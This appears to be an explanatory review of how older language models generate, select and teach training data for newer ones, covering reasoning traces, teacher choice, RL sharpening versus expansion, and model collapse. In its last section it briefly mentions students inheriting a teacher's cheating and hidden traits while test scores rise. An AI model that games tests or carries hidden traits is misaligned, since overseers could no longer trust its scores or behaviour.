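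The smallest writer was clearly worse, but increasing the writer's size beyond 1 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. Differences of about a point probably mean little. For example, the 2.9-billion-parameter student did worse with the 4B writer than with either the 1B or the 12B writer, for no obvious reason. A more complicated prompt, which asked the writer to plan before rewriting, did work better with a 4B model than with a 1B model.

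In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the largest student model learned as much from text rewritten by a model a sixth of its size as from text rewritten by one more than four times its size. Most of the facts in a rewritten page come from the person who wrote the original, and the older model mainly rearranges them into a form that is easier to learn from. A developer therefore doesn't need last year's best model for this work. The researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce a 486-billion-token dataset, which outperformed earlier synthetic datasets and cost up to 30 times less to generate. But all their student models were small and were trained on little text by current standards, and the benchmarks did not include the long reasoning problems used to compare frontier models.

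Older models can also select text for a new model to train on without changing the text. Meta's Llama-3-70B graded web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the classifier that Niklaus and colleagues used to sort their pages is based on those grades. A student trained only on pages graded 4 or 5 scored 11.8, compared with 8.8 for one trained only on pages graded 0 or 1. Choosing good pages over bad ones therefore made nearly as much difference as turning half of the good pages into word problems.

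Some researchers go further and use no ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of questions, reasoning traces and answers. Two otherwise identical models were trained on Wikipedia or educational documents instead, then briefly fine-tuned to answer in the right format. They scored 11 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model.

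Niklaus and colleagues got nearly the opposite result, with SYNTH second to last among the eight existing datasets they compared. Their test questions required the model to continue a text, while SYNTH trains a model to answer questions and follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference. A synthetic dataset's results can depend on how closely its format matches the test's.

### Solved problems, reasoning traces and agent sessions

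An older model can also produce text that has no human original. To create reasoning data, a developer collects or generates problems, has a reasoning model solve them, and may then filter the solutions. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) tested these steps in more than 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training data. In each experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 31,600 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions unless the experiment called for another teacher.

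The choice of problems mattered a lot. With the same teacher, the best set of programming problems led to an average score of 38.8% across eight benchmarks, and the worst to 21.6%. Problems written by a model could be as good as those written by people. The best model-written set of maths problems led to 58.8% on the maths benchmarks, and the best human-written set to 58.5%. Mixing in more sources made the results worse. The average fell from 41.3% with the two best programming sources to 36.4% with the best 16. Keeping only the problems that another model rated as hardest improved the results.

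Sampling several solutions to each problem from the teacher also worked well. Guha and colleagues could enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold this way, and training on 16 solutions to each of a few problems was about as effective as training on one solution to each of many. But none of the methods they tried for removing bad solutions improved results significantly.

The teacher's relative strength probably explains why that result seems to contradict the logic of rejection sampling. A model that trains on its own attempts depends on the filter to improve. R1 was far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so the student could learn a lot even from R1's unfiltered solutions. A company training its strongest model is closer to the case of a model training on its own attempts, and should expect to need the filter more.

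*It's All Training* reports the effect of removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH and retraining the 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers for the same number of tokens. The model's accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, at 41.8% compared with 42.2%. At this size, most of the benefit came from the questions and answers.

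Recorded agent sessions are a newer kind of data. Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The record contains what the model wrote and what the computer returned, so a student can learn how to recover from a failed attempt. Because the error messages came from running real software, the record, unlike a rewritten web page, contains information that neither the model nor a human author supplied. Tests at the end show whether the fix worked, so the developer can discard failed sessions. Motif 3's software-engineering specialist learned from successful sessions of this general kind.

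### Does early reasoning data still help after RL?

Adding older models' reasoning traces to pretraining could give a model only a temporary advantage. If RL would have taught the same skills anyway, the traces would save time but not improve the final model.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the largest open test of this. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline trained only on a general mix of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the mix, or about 200 billion tokens. One trained on a large, varied NVIDIA dataset of uneven quality, another on the 1.2 million examples that Guha and colleagues had collected, and the third on both. The researchers then put all four through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on high-quality traces and trained the two extreme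 cases further with RL.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Large, varied set | 64.1% | 46.7% | not tested |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The tests became harder after pretraining, so only scores within a column are comparable. The model that read both sets led by 11 points after pretraining, 21 after SFT, and 19 after RL. On AIME 2024, its final score was 45.2%, compared with 12.3% for the baseline. Even with twice as much SFT data, the baseline averaged 34.0%, below the weakest of the other three models.

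Adding high-quality traces to the large set left the average score unchanged after pretraining but raised it by about four points after SFT. A developer that judged its pretraining data only by testing the base model would have missed the gain.

The result for the small set is harder to interpret because the model must have read each of its 1.2 million examples many times. Without repetition, the examples would have had to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens. Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pretraining, but repetition may explain some of the difference between the two sets' results.

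Part of the final gap may also have arisen after pretraining. Before SFT and RL, the baseline averaged 47.1% on the broad knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the model trained on both sets averaged 54.5%. Afterward, their averages were 38.9% and 64.9%. The testing method changed between these stages, but the post-training recipe seems to have worked badly for the baseline and well for the other model. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, the baseline's final score was only 3.5 points below the other model's.

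Doubling the baseline's SFT data gave it far less than the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data it had missed. Many developers would now make up the difference with a mid-training stage, which is a much larger intervention. The experiment shows that a model needs a lot of reasoning data before RL, but it doesn't show that the data has to come at the very beginning of training.

A fair comparison should also count the cost of writing the data. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote 200 billion tokens, it would use

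$$2\times(32\times10^{9})\times(200\times10^{9})\approx1.3\times10^{22}$$

operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{22}$, so the teacher's writing would add roughly a quarter to the bill. In practice it might add more, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. The developer can reuse the text for later models, which spreads the cost.

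In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, which reports a controlled experiment designed to separate what each training stage contributes. With the same compute budget, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems of a kind not in the training data. This supports spending some of the budget on preparing a model before RL, though it does not show that the preparatory data has to come from an older model.

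The evidence for agent tasks is more limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training recipe for preparing a base model for agent work. After full SFT, the mid-trained model solved 63.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first try, compared with 61.2% without mid-training. After 20 steps of RL, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. The lead on problems solved at least once in three tries shrank from 2.3 points after SFT to 1.3 after RL. The researchers ran each version only once, and 20 steps are too few for RL to add much, so they conclude only that the advantage is not lost when RL begins.

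### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

Guha and colleagues used R1 as their default teacher until they found that QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher despite scoring lower than R1 on their target benchmarks. They used QwQ-32B to write the solutions for their final dataset. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on this dataset scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1's pipeline. The two students' training also differed in other ways, so the choice of teacher explains only part of the gap.

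Other researchers found the same pattern with more combinations of teacher and student in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026). Models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught worse than QwQ-32B, and R1's traces did little for a 3-billion-parameter student. A weak 4-billion-parameter teacher also failed with a 14-billion-parameter student. Traces from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models often gave poor results, perhaps because their style of reasoning was unfamiliar to students from other model families. Neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark scores reliably predicted how much a student would learn. This fits what Hong and colleagues found when they compared sibling teachers with larger ones in on-policy distillation.

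A teacher's strength still matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends first checking that distillation improves the student, then choosing the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially. This advice is for small models on specialised tasks, where a student has more to learn from a teacher's competence. R1 and QwQ-32B were both strong reasoners compared with a 7-billion-parameter student, so other qualities of their writing could determine which taught better.

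The best teacher can also change from one training stage to the next. Mistral trained its small Ministral 3 models to match a teacher's token probabilities. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited from the stronger Medium 3.1.

Mistral also compared the base and post-trained versions of the same model as pretraining teachers. Students of the post-trained version did better on science and mathematics and about equally well on general knowledge. A new base model can therefore pick up some of what its predecessor learned in post-training while still training on ordinary documents. This is one way, along with synthetic traces, for the results of one generation's RL to reach the next generation's pretraining.

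A company at the frontier has no stronger teacher to use, so it most needs to know whether a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that it can, at least when the student learns from token probabilities during pretraining. Making the teacher stronger sometimes made the student worse. When students trained on a lot of text, teachers of their own size worked better than larger ones, and among large teachers, those trained on less text worked better than those trained on more.

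One plausible reason is that the student usually also learns from the real next token in each document, so it can keep improving after it matches its teacher. Even a mediocre teacher can add useful information about which other tokens were also reasonable. This explanation is weaker for synthetic reasoning traces, which contain no human text to offset the teacher's errors.

### What the closed developers have disclosed

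Evidence about closed developers ranges from their own technical documents to rumour. OpenAI has given the clearest account of one model generating training data for the next, first in a remark on stage and later in a legal disclosure.

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, an OpenAI researcher said the company had used its reasoning model o3 to write a synthetic curriculum meant to teach GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. He described the data as "shaped in a way to teach rather than just to fill space", and said the approach foreshadowed a loop in which each generation does more to train the next. The transcript published by the note-taking service Coconote names the speaker only as Seb or Sebastian. He was almost certainly Sébastien Bubeck, whom OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) lists as a contributor. He did not say how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3,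 when in training that data was used, or how GPT-5 would have performed without it.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also discussed synthetic data in GPT-5. In quotations published by the newsletter Forward Future, he said it was working especially well for code, but he did not name the model that produced it.

OpenAI's written documents from the same day do not mention any of this. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists public internet data, data from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. The list begins with "including", so it is not presented as complete. The card gives no indication that o3 had helped train GPT-5, so a system card that doesn't mention synthetic data is poor evidence that the developer used none. By 2026, OpenAI had documented the practice in its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists GPT-5.4,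 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data.

Anthropic has documented less. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 confirms the use of synthetic data from other models but does not name them. Most of the more specific claims are rumours or inferences. In June 2024, *Frontiers in synthetic data*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, mentioned a rumour that Anthropic was applying its Constitutional AI method at pretraining scale. It also inferred that the small, fast Claude Haiku might be distilled, though its main clue was Google's research on on-policy distillation. Another rumour held that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it private to help train the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger model had been involved in training Sonnet.

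Google distilled the small Gemini 1.5 Flash model from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the Gemini 1.5 technical report as quoted by Interconnects. Both models belong to the same generation, so this was compression. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists making smaller versions of flagship models as a typical reason for developers to distil their own models. Google's more recent training summary confirms the use of synthetic data from the Gemini 3 family, but does not specify whether one generation's outputs were used to train the next.

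An older model can help select training data for a newer one. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, Meta says that earlier Llama models were good at recognising high-quality text, so it used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected training text for Llama 3. Llama 3 was the stronger model, but Llama 2 did not need to be able to write the text it helped select. Meta also used synthetic data for code, reasoning and long documents, though the passage does not name the model that generated it.

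NVIDIA documented a student model outperforming its teacher. For Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, NVIDIA ran several rounds in which a model generated data, a reward model filtered it, and a newer model trained on the result. Interconnects quotes NVIDIA's observation that the teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model". The result shows that training on a weaker model's output need not hold back a stronger one. It doesn't show how much that output helped, because NVIDIA also improved the base model between rounds.

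Open developers also learn from other companies' models. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects article by an author at the research institute Ai2, says that Ai2's Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models, and that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones. Some of the improvement between generations of these models may therefore come from better teacher models built by other developers. Their published recipes show that the method works for a developer that is catching up, but a company training the world's strongest model is in a different position.

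### Was o1 mainly a source of training data?

In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". On this theory, if o1 eventually reached the right answer to a problem, OpenAI could cut the dead ends and use the clean solution as a training example for o3.

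Suppose o1 solved a problem in 20,000 tokens, but spent the first 18,000 on approaches that failed. A model trained on only the last 2,000 would learn to go straight to the solution. It could then spend the 18,000 tokens it saved on a harder problem, and its successes would train the next model. This is expert iteration across generations, with long reasoning replacing the tree search that taught the Hex network. Gwern compared this to DeepMind's Go programs, whose networks eventually played well with very little search.

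Open models show that the mechanism can work. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on filtered solutions from an intermediate version, and its general model V3 learned from an earlier R1. OpenAI's disclosures also broadly fit Gwern's theory. Seven months after Gwern's comment, OpenAI said that o3 had written training material for GPT-5, and a year later it listed three GPT-5 models as sources for Astra.

The details fit less well. The launch remarks describe a curriculum for teaching complex topics, which sounds more like a set of textbooks than like o3's own solutions with the dead ends removed. o3 could write accurate, clear textbooks without having solved anything new. OpenAI's disclosures also don't cover the step Gwern named, from o1 to o3. Rumours in 2024 that OpenAI was pretraining its next large model, code-named Orion, on o1's output remain unconfirmed.

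RL could also explain the improvement from o1 to o3. During RL, every problem a model solves serves as training data for that same model. OpenAI could have produced o3 from o1 by running RL for longer on more problems, without saving o1's solutions to train a successor. From outside, either method would look like a steady improvement from one model to the next.

GPT-5's efficiency is suggestive but ambiguous in the same way. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. This could result from training on solutions without dead ends, or from penalizing long answers during RL, which is how DeepSeek trained its specialists for short reasoning.

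The theory also depends on a verifier, so it is more plausible for o1's mathematics and programming than for its essays or business plans. Even in mathematics, a program that removes dead ends might not remove faulty reasoning.

No disclosure establishes o1's main purpose. OpenAI sold access to o1 and o3, and o3 was available in ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it, so these models also had a commercial use. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version, when it could have used the computing power to train o3. A company can both sell access to a model and use spare chips to have it generate training data.

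OpenAI's reasoning models show users a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, and the company treats collecting their outputs to train a competing model as a breach of its terms, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. The traces would be valuable to a rival, given how much DeepSeek's base model learned from a few thousand of R1-Zero's. That is reason enough for OpenAI to hide them, so its secrecy, which is sometimes taken as a further clue, is only weak evidence that it trains its own next model on them.

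## Does the loop teach models anything new, or only make them more reliable?

Repeated distillation can keep improving frontier models only if the loop produces solutions that earlier models could not reach. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) and rejection sampling do this. Some think these methods only sharpen a model, so that it finds most of the time the correct solutions it used to find occasionally. Others think they can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. If training only sharpens models, a successor that learns from the results can solve roughly the same problems, and further rounds soon add little.

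Most published RL runs on familiar mathematics and programming problems seem to make models more reliable at what they could already do. Controlled experiments do show models gaining new abilities, mainly on problems just beyond what they could solve before.

### How to measure what a model can reach

The usual test compares two models' pass@k, their success within k attempts, as k grows. Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems. Model A can solve 80 of them, but has only a 5% chance on each attempt. Model B can solve 60, with a 90% chance on each attempt. Their expected scores are:

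| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 16 | 45% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

Model A overtakes Model B at 28 attempts. If RL had turned A into B, the model's ordinary score would have risen by 50 points, but it would have lost the ability to solve 20 problems.

Model A is more useful when there is a proof checker and a large budget, because the checker can pick out the one attempt that worked. Nobody could find A's right answers among the wrong ones without a verifier. The absolute frontier is what models can do regardless of budget, so on problems a verifier can check, it depends more on pass@k at large k than on the score from one attempt.

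Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number, $n$, count the right ones, $c$, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ of them would include at least one right attempt:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong attempts. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. The model's score is the average over all problems.

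If every attempt fails, the formula gives zero, but the true success rate may be higher. After 256 failures, a rate of up to 1.2% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 1,024, a rate of up to 0.3%. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so "out of reach" can only mean too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts.

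### The evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on mathematics with pictures. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

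Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, and on MATH-500:

| RL steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

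On Omni-MATH, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. Five other RL algorithms gave results broadly similar to GRPO's.

The two kinds of model also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can commit the model to one approach and suppress a rarer one that works.

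Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results showed the same crossover, and a program is much less likely to pass by luck because it must satisfy a whole set of tests. Guessing probably does not explain the pattern, though the AIME check covered only six problems per model.

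*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct, and concludes that RL promotes correct reasoning. RL could still be sharpening an existing ability if the base model sometimes reasoned correctly too.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples from R1's pipeline. It solved substantially more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while the RL methods they tested do not. But the teacher was far stronger than the student, so the result doesn't show how the strongest model could learn to solve problems that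 its predecessors couldn't.

### Does longer training help?

Yue and colleagues' training run lasted only 450 steps, and expansion may take longer. ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA recipe, tested this by continuing RL on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for thousands of steps, with measures to keep the model exploring. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, the ProRL paper reported sustained expansion on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

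Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, gave the starting model many more attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's first version succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, which is evidence that training expanded what the model could solve.

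Across 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics. Longer RL can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve on particular tasks while reducing it overall.

More training steps alone may not help much beyond a certain point. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 led to further improvement, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include rare successes. The average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.85, compared with 62.02 when training continued with 16 attempts. A gain of about one point in an average score doesn't show that the model could solve anything new.

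Some gains are even less interesting than sharpening, because the starting model simply ran out of tokens before it answered. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. The study splits each gain into three parts:

- **Finishing** means answering within the token limit.
- **Reliability** means being right more often once finished.
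- **Reach** means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight completed attempts, minus problems where the reverse happened.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where RL had helped at the shorter limit, the starting model scored 44% and the RL model 68%, but the starting model reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from greater reliability.

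Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and found just five real differences. In most of the other cases, the starting model found the answer when given more attempts. The physics problems mainly test whether skills learned from mathematics carry over to physics, since most of these models saw little or no physics during RL. But reach was also small on contest mathematics, which the models had trained on.

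*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. RL raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### A few important decisions

Sharpening involves more than making a model's most likely answers more common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of RL on Qwen3-4B-Base without training it. RL had raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, which makes already likely responses even more likely, brought no meaningful gain over picking the most likely token at each step.

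Using a few of the RL model's tokens worked much better. Zhang and colleagues used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. About 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, and the score rose to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain, but later token choices mattered more.

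The base model could evidently write almost all of a good solution once something steered it at the right moments. With 256 attempts, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. So most of the accuracy gain did not require losing as much variety as the RL model did.

### When RL finds something new

Standard benchmarks can make new abilities hard to detect. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts before RL, which left few problems it could newly learn to solve. Pretraining data may also have included similar problems or other models' reasoning. Controlled experiments avoid both issues by training small models from scratch on invented tasks.

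*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports such an experiment with 100-million-parameter models pretrained on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only sometimes. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard.

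The same researchers pretrained models on problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, but only the simplest problems set in another, and varied how much of the data came from the second kind. When the second kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, RL could extend the model's skill to the hardest problems of that kind. At 0.1%, RL failed. Pretraining had to include enough of the simple problems, but it didn't have to include the hard solutions.

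*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an even more transparent setting, in which a model is trained to shorten strings of letters using fixed replacement rules. The model had to reduce each string to a target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply one rule at a time on the harder strings. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at those difficulty levels within 16 attempts.

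It did so by combining rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The pretraining data contained only steps that applied one rule, and training did not explicitly reward shortcuts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check that the new steps were valid.

The researchers found the same effect in Qwen3-4B on a task that involves simplifying logic circuits. At four difficulty levels where single steps would not fit within the limit, the model after RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved them in 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tested the model after RL on 9 circuits for a shortcut that training had never required, and it used the shortcut correctly on 7 of them.

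A longer token limit might have let the starting models solve more of these problems one step at a time, so part of the gain resembles what Yang calls finishing. But the RL models finished by working out valid shortcuts, not just by hesitating less.

The experiment also points to a risk in relying on filtered traces. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy by rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest version of the distillation loop. It improved faster than the GRPO copy at first but then stalled. SFT trains the model to copy any invalid steps in a successful trace, whereas GRPO also uses failed traces and discourages steps that are more common in them.

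Models do not always learn to combine skills so easily. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills seldom taught models to use them together, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew how to solve each part of a problem learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts only if earlier SFT had included two-part examples.

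### Moving the starting point

These results may conflict because the effect of RL depends on what the model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues this and supports it with synthetic tests, in which RL improved only models that already succeeded on some attempts. After supervised training on combined steps gave a model its first successes, RL produced large gains.

An older model's output could help its successor by making successes common enough for RL to reinforce. Suppose one base model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has only a 0.16% chance of containing a success, so RL rarely has one to reinforce. If the next base model trains on better reasoning data and succeeds 5% of the time, that chance rises to 56%. RL can then push the model's success rate towards 90%, and the finished model can write reliable solutions for the generation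 after that.

Even if each RL run in this sequence only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve, the models could keep improving, as long as learning to solve current problems makes some harder ones at least occasionally solvable. Otherwise, the third generation will be good at the same problems as the second.

On long tasks, greater reliability can also let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the chance to 95% per step, it will complete the proof about 13% of the time. The same improvement would look like sharpening if researchers tested single steps, but like expansion if they tested the whole proof.

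### Tests over several rounds

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the starting point in three rounds. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the student trained on the solutions with SFT before RL began. They then chose the next round's problems by sampling from the improved model.

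They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the starting versions left 538 problems unsolved. After training, the models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that the starting versions had solved.

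But the starting scores look suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, while DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A tight token limit or a problem with answer formats could explain this. If so, the model may have solved some of the new problems only because it learned to finish within the limit or format its answers correctly. Ordinary RL also did better than the three-round method on two of the three tests for Qwen3-8B. Because the solutions came from a separate teacher, the experiment does not show that a model's own output would have been enough.

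Other experiments do use the model as its own teacher. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) compares three schedules for updating the teacher of a model that reasons about images. Progress stalled when the teacher stayed the same throughout. Training became unstable and collapsed when the improved student replaced the teacher after every training step. Gains continued when the student replaced the teacher only between rounds. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a model that learns from its own revised answers. Improvement levelled off in the first phase, and updating the teacher allowed further gains. A better model can therefore be a better teacher for the next round, but these gains could still come from greater reliability rather than new abilities.

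*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests more directly, but on a much smaller scale, whether a model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Its method uses feedback on a model's failed attempts to update the model's weights while it works on a problem. On one of 19 hard questions, the base model and a version that saw feedback but did not update its weights each failed 2,750 times. The model that kept training found a solution after 321 attempts. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question, and the base model could have a 0.1% success rate and still fail 2,750 times.

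None of these experiments tests whether adding a model's own verified solutions to a successor's pretraining data lets the successor solve more problems at large k.

### What the 2026 mathematics results add

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The training data could not have contained finished solutions, and where a proof checker accepted every step, a lucky final answer cannot explain the result. Any limits researchers find in small RL runs have not stopped the whole process of building and running these systems from producing new results.

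The proofs do not show which part of the process was responsible. It could have been a larger pretraining run, better data from older models, more RL, better tools or more attempts. To separate these causes, a developer would have to give the same problem, tools and budget to versions of the model that differ in only one of these respects. Even a clear failure by the base model would be hard to interpret, because a model may be unable to complete a long proof although it can do each step.

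## What goes wrong when models learn from models?

Training on a model's output passes on the teacher's faults along with its skills. Model collapse is the best-known danger, but it is unlikely to stop a developer that keeps its human-written text and checks what its models write. Loss of variety matters more in practice, because it leaves later rounds of training with less varied outputs to select from. Cheating and hidden traits are worse for safety, because a student can pick them up while its test scores keep rising.

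### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each generation of a model trains on text generated by the previous one. Rare patterns disappear first, because the next model can't learn a pattern that happens to be missing from the previous model's output.

Suppose each model writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns exactly how often each phrase appears in that sample. If each sentence has probability $q$ of containing a phrase, the chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is $(1-q)^{1000}$.

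| Original share of sentences | Expected appearances | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | Chance it is gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | about 18% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | about 84% |

On average, sampling leaves the rare phrase's share unchanged, but once the share reaches zero, it stays there. If every sentence contains exactly one phrase, a single phrase eventually takes over, and each phrase's chance of doing so equals its original share. Larger samples greatly delay this. In a million sentences, the 0.1% phrase would appear about 1,000 times and be unlikely to disappear for many generations. Real models also add errors because they cannot represent or learn the distribution perfectly.

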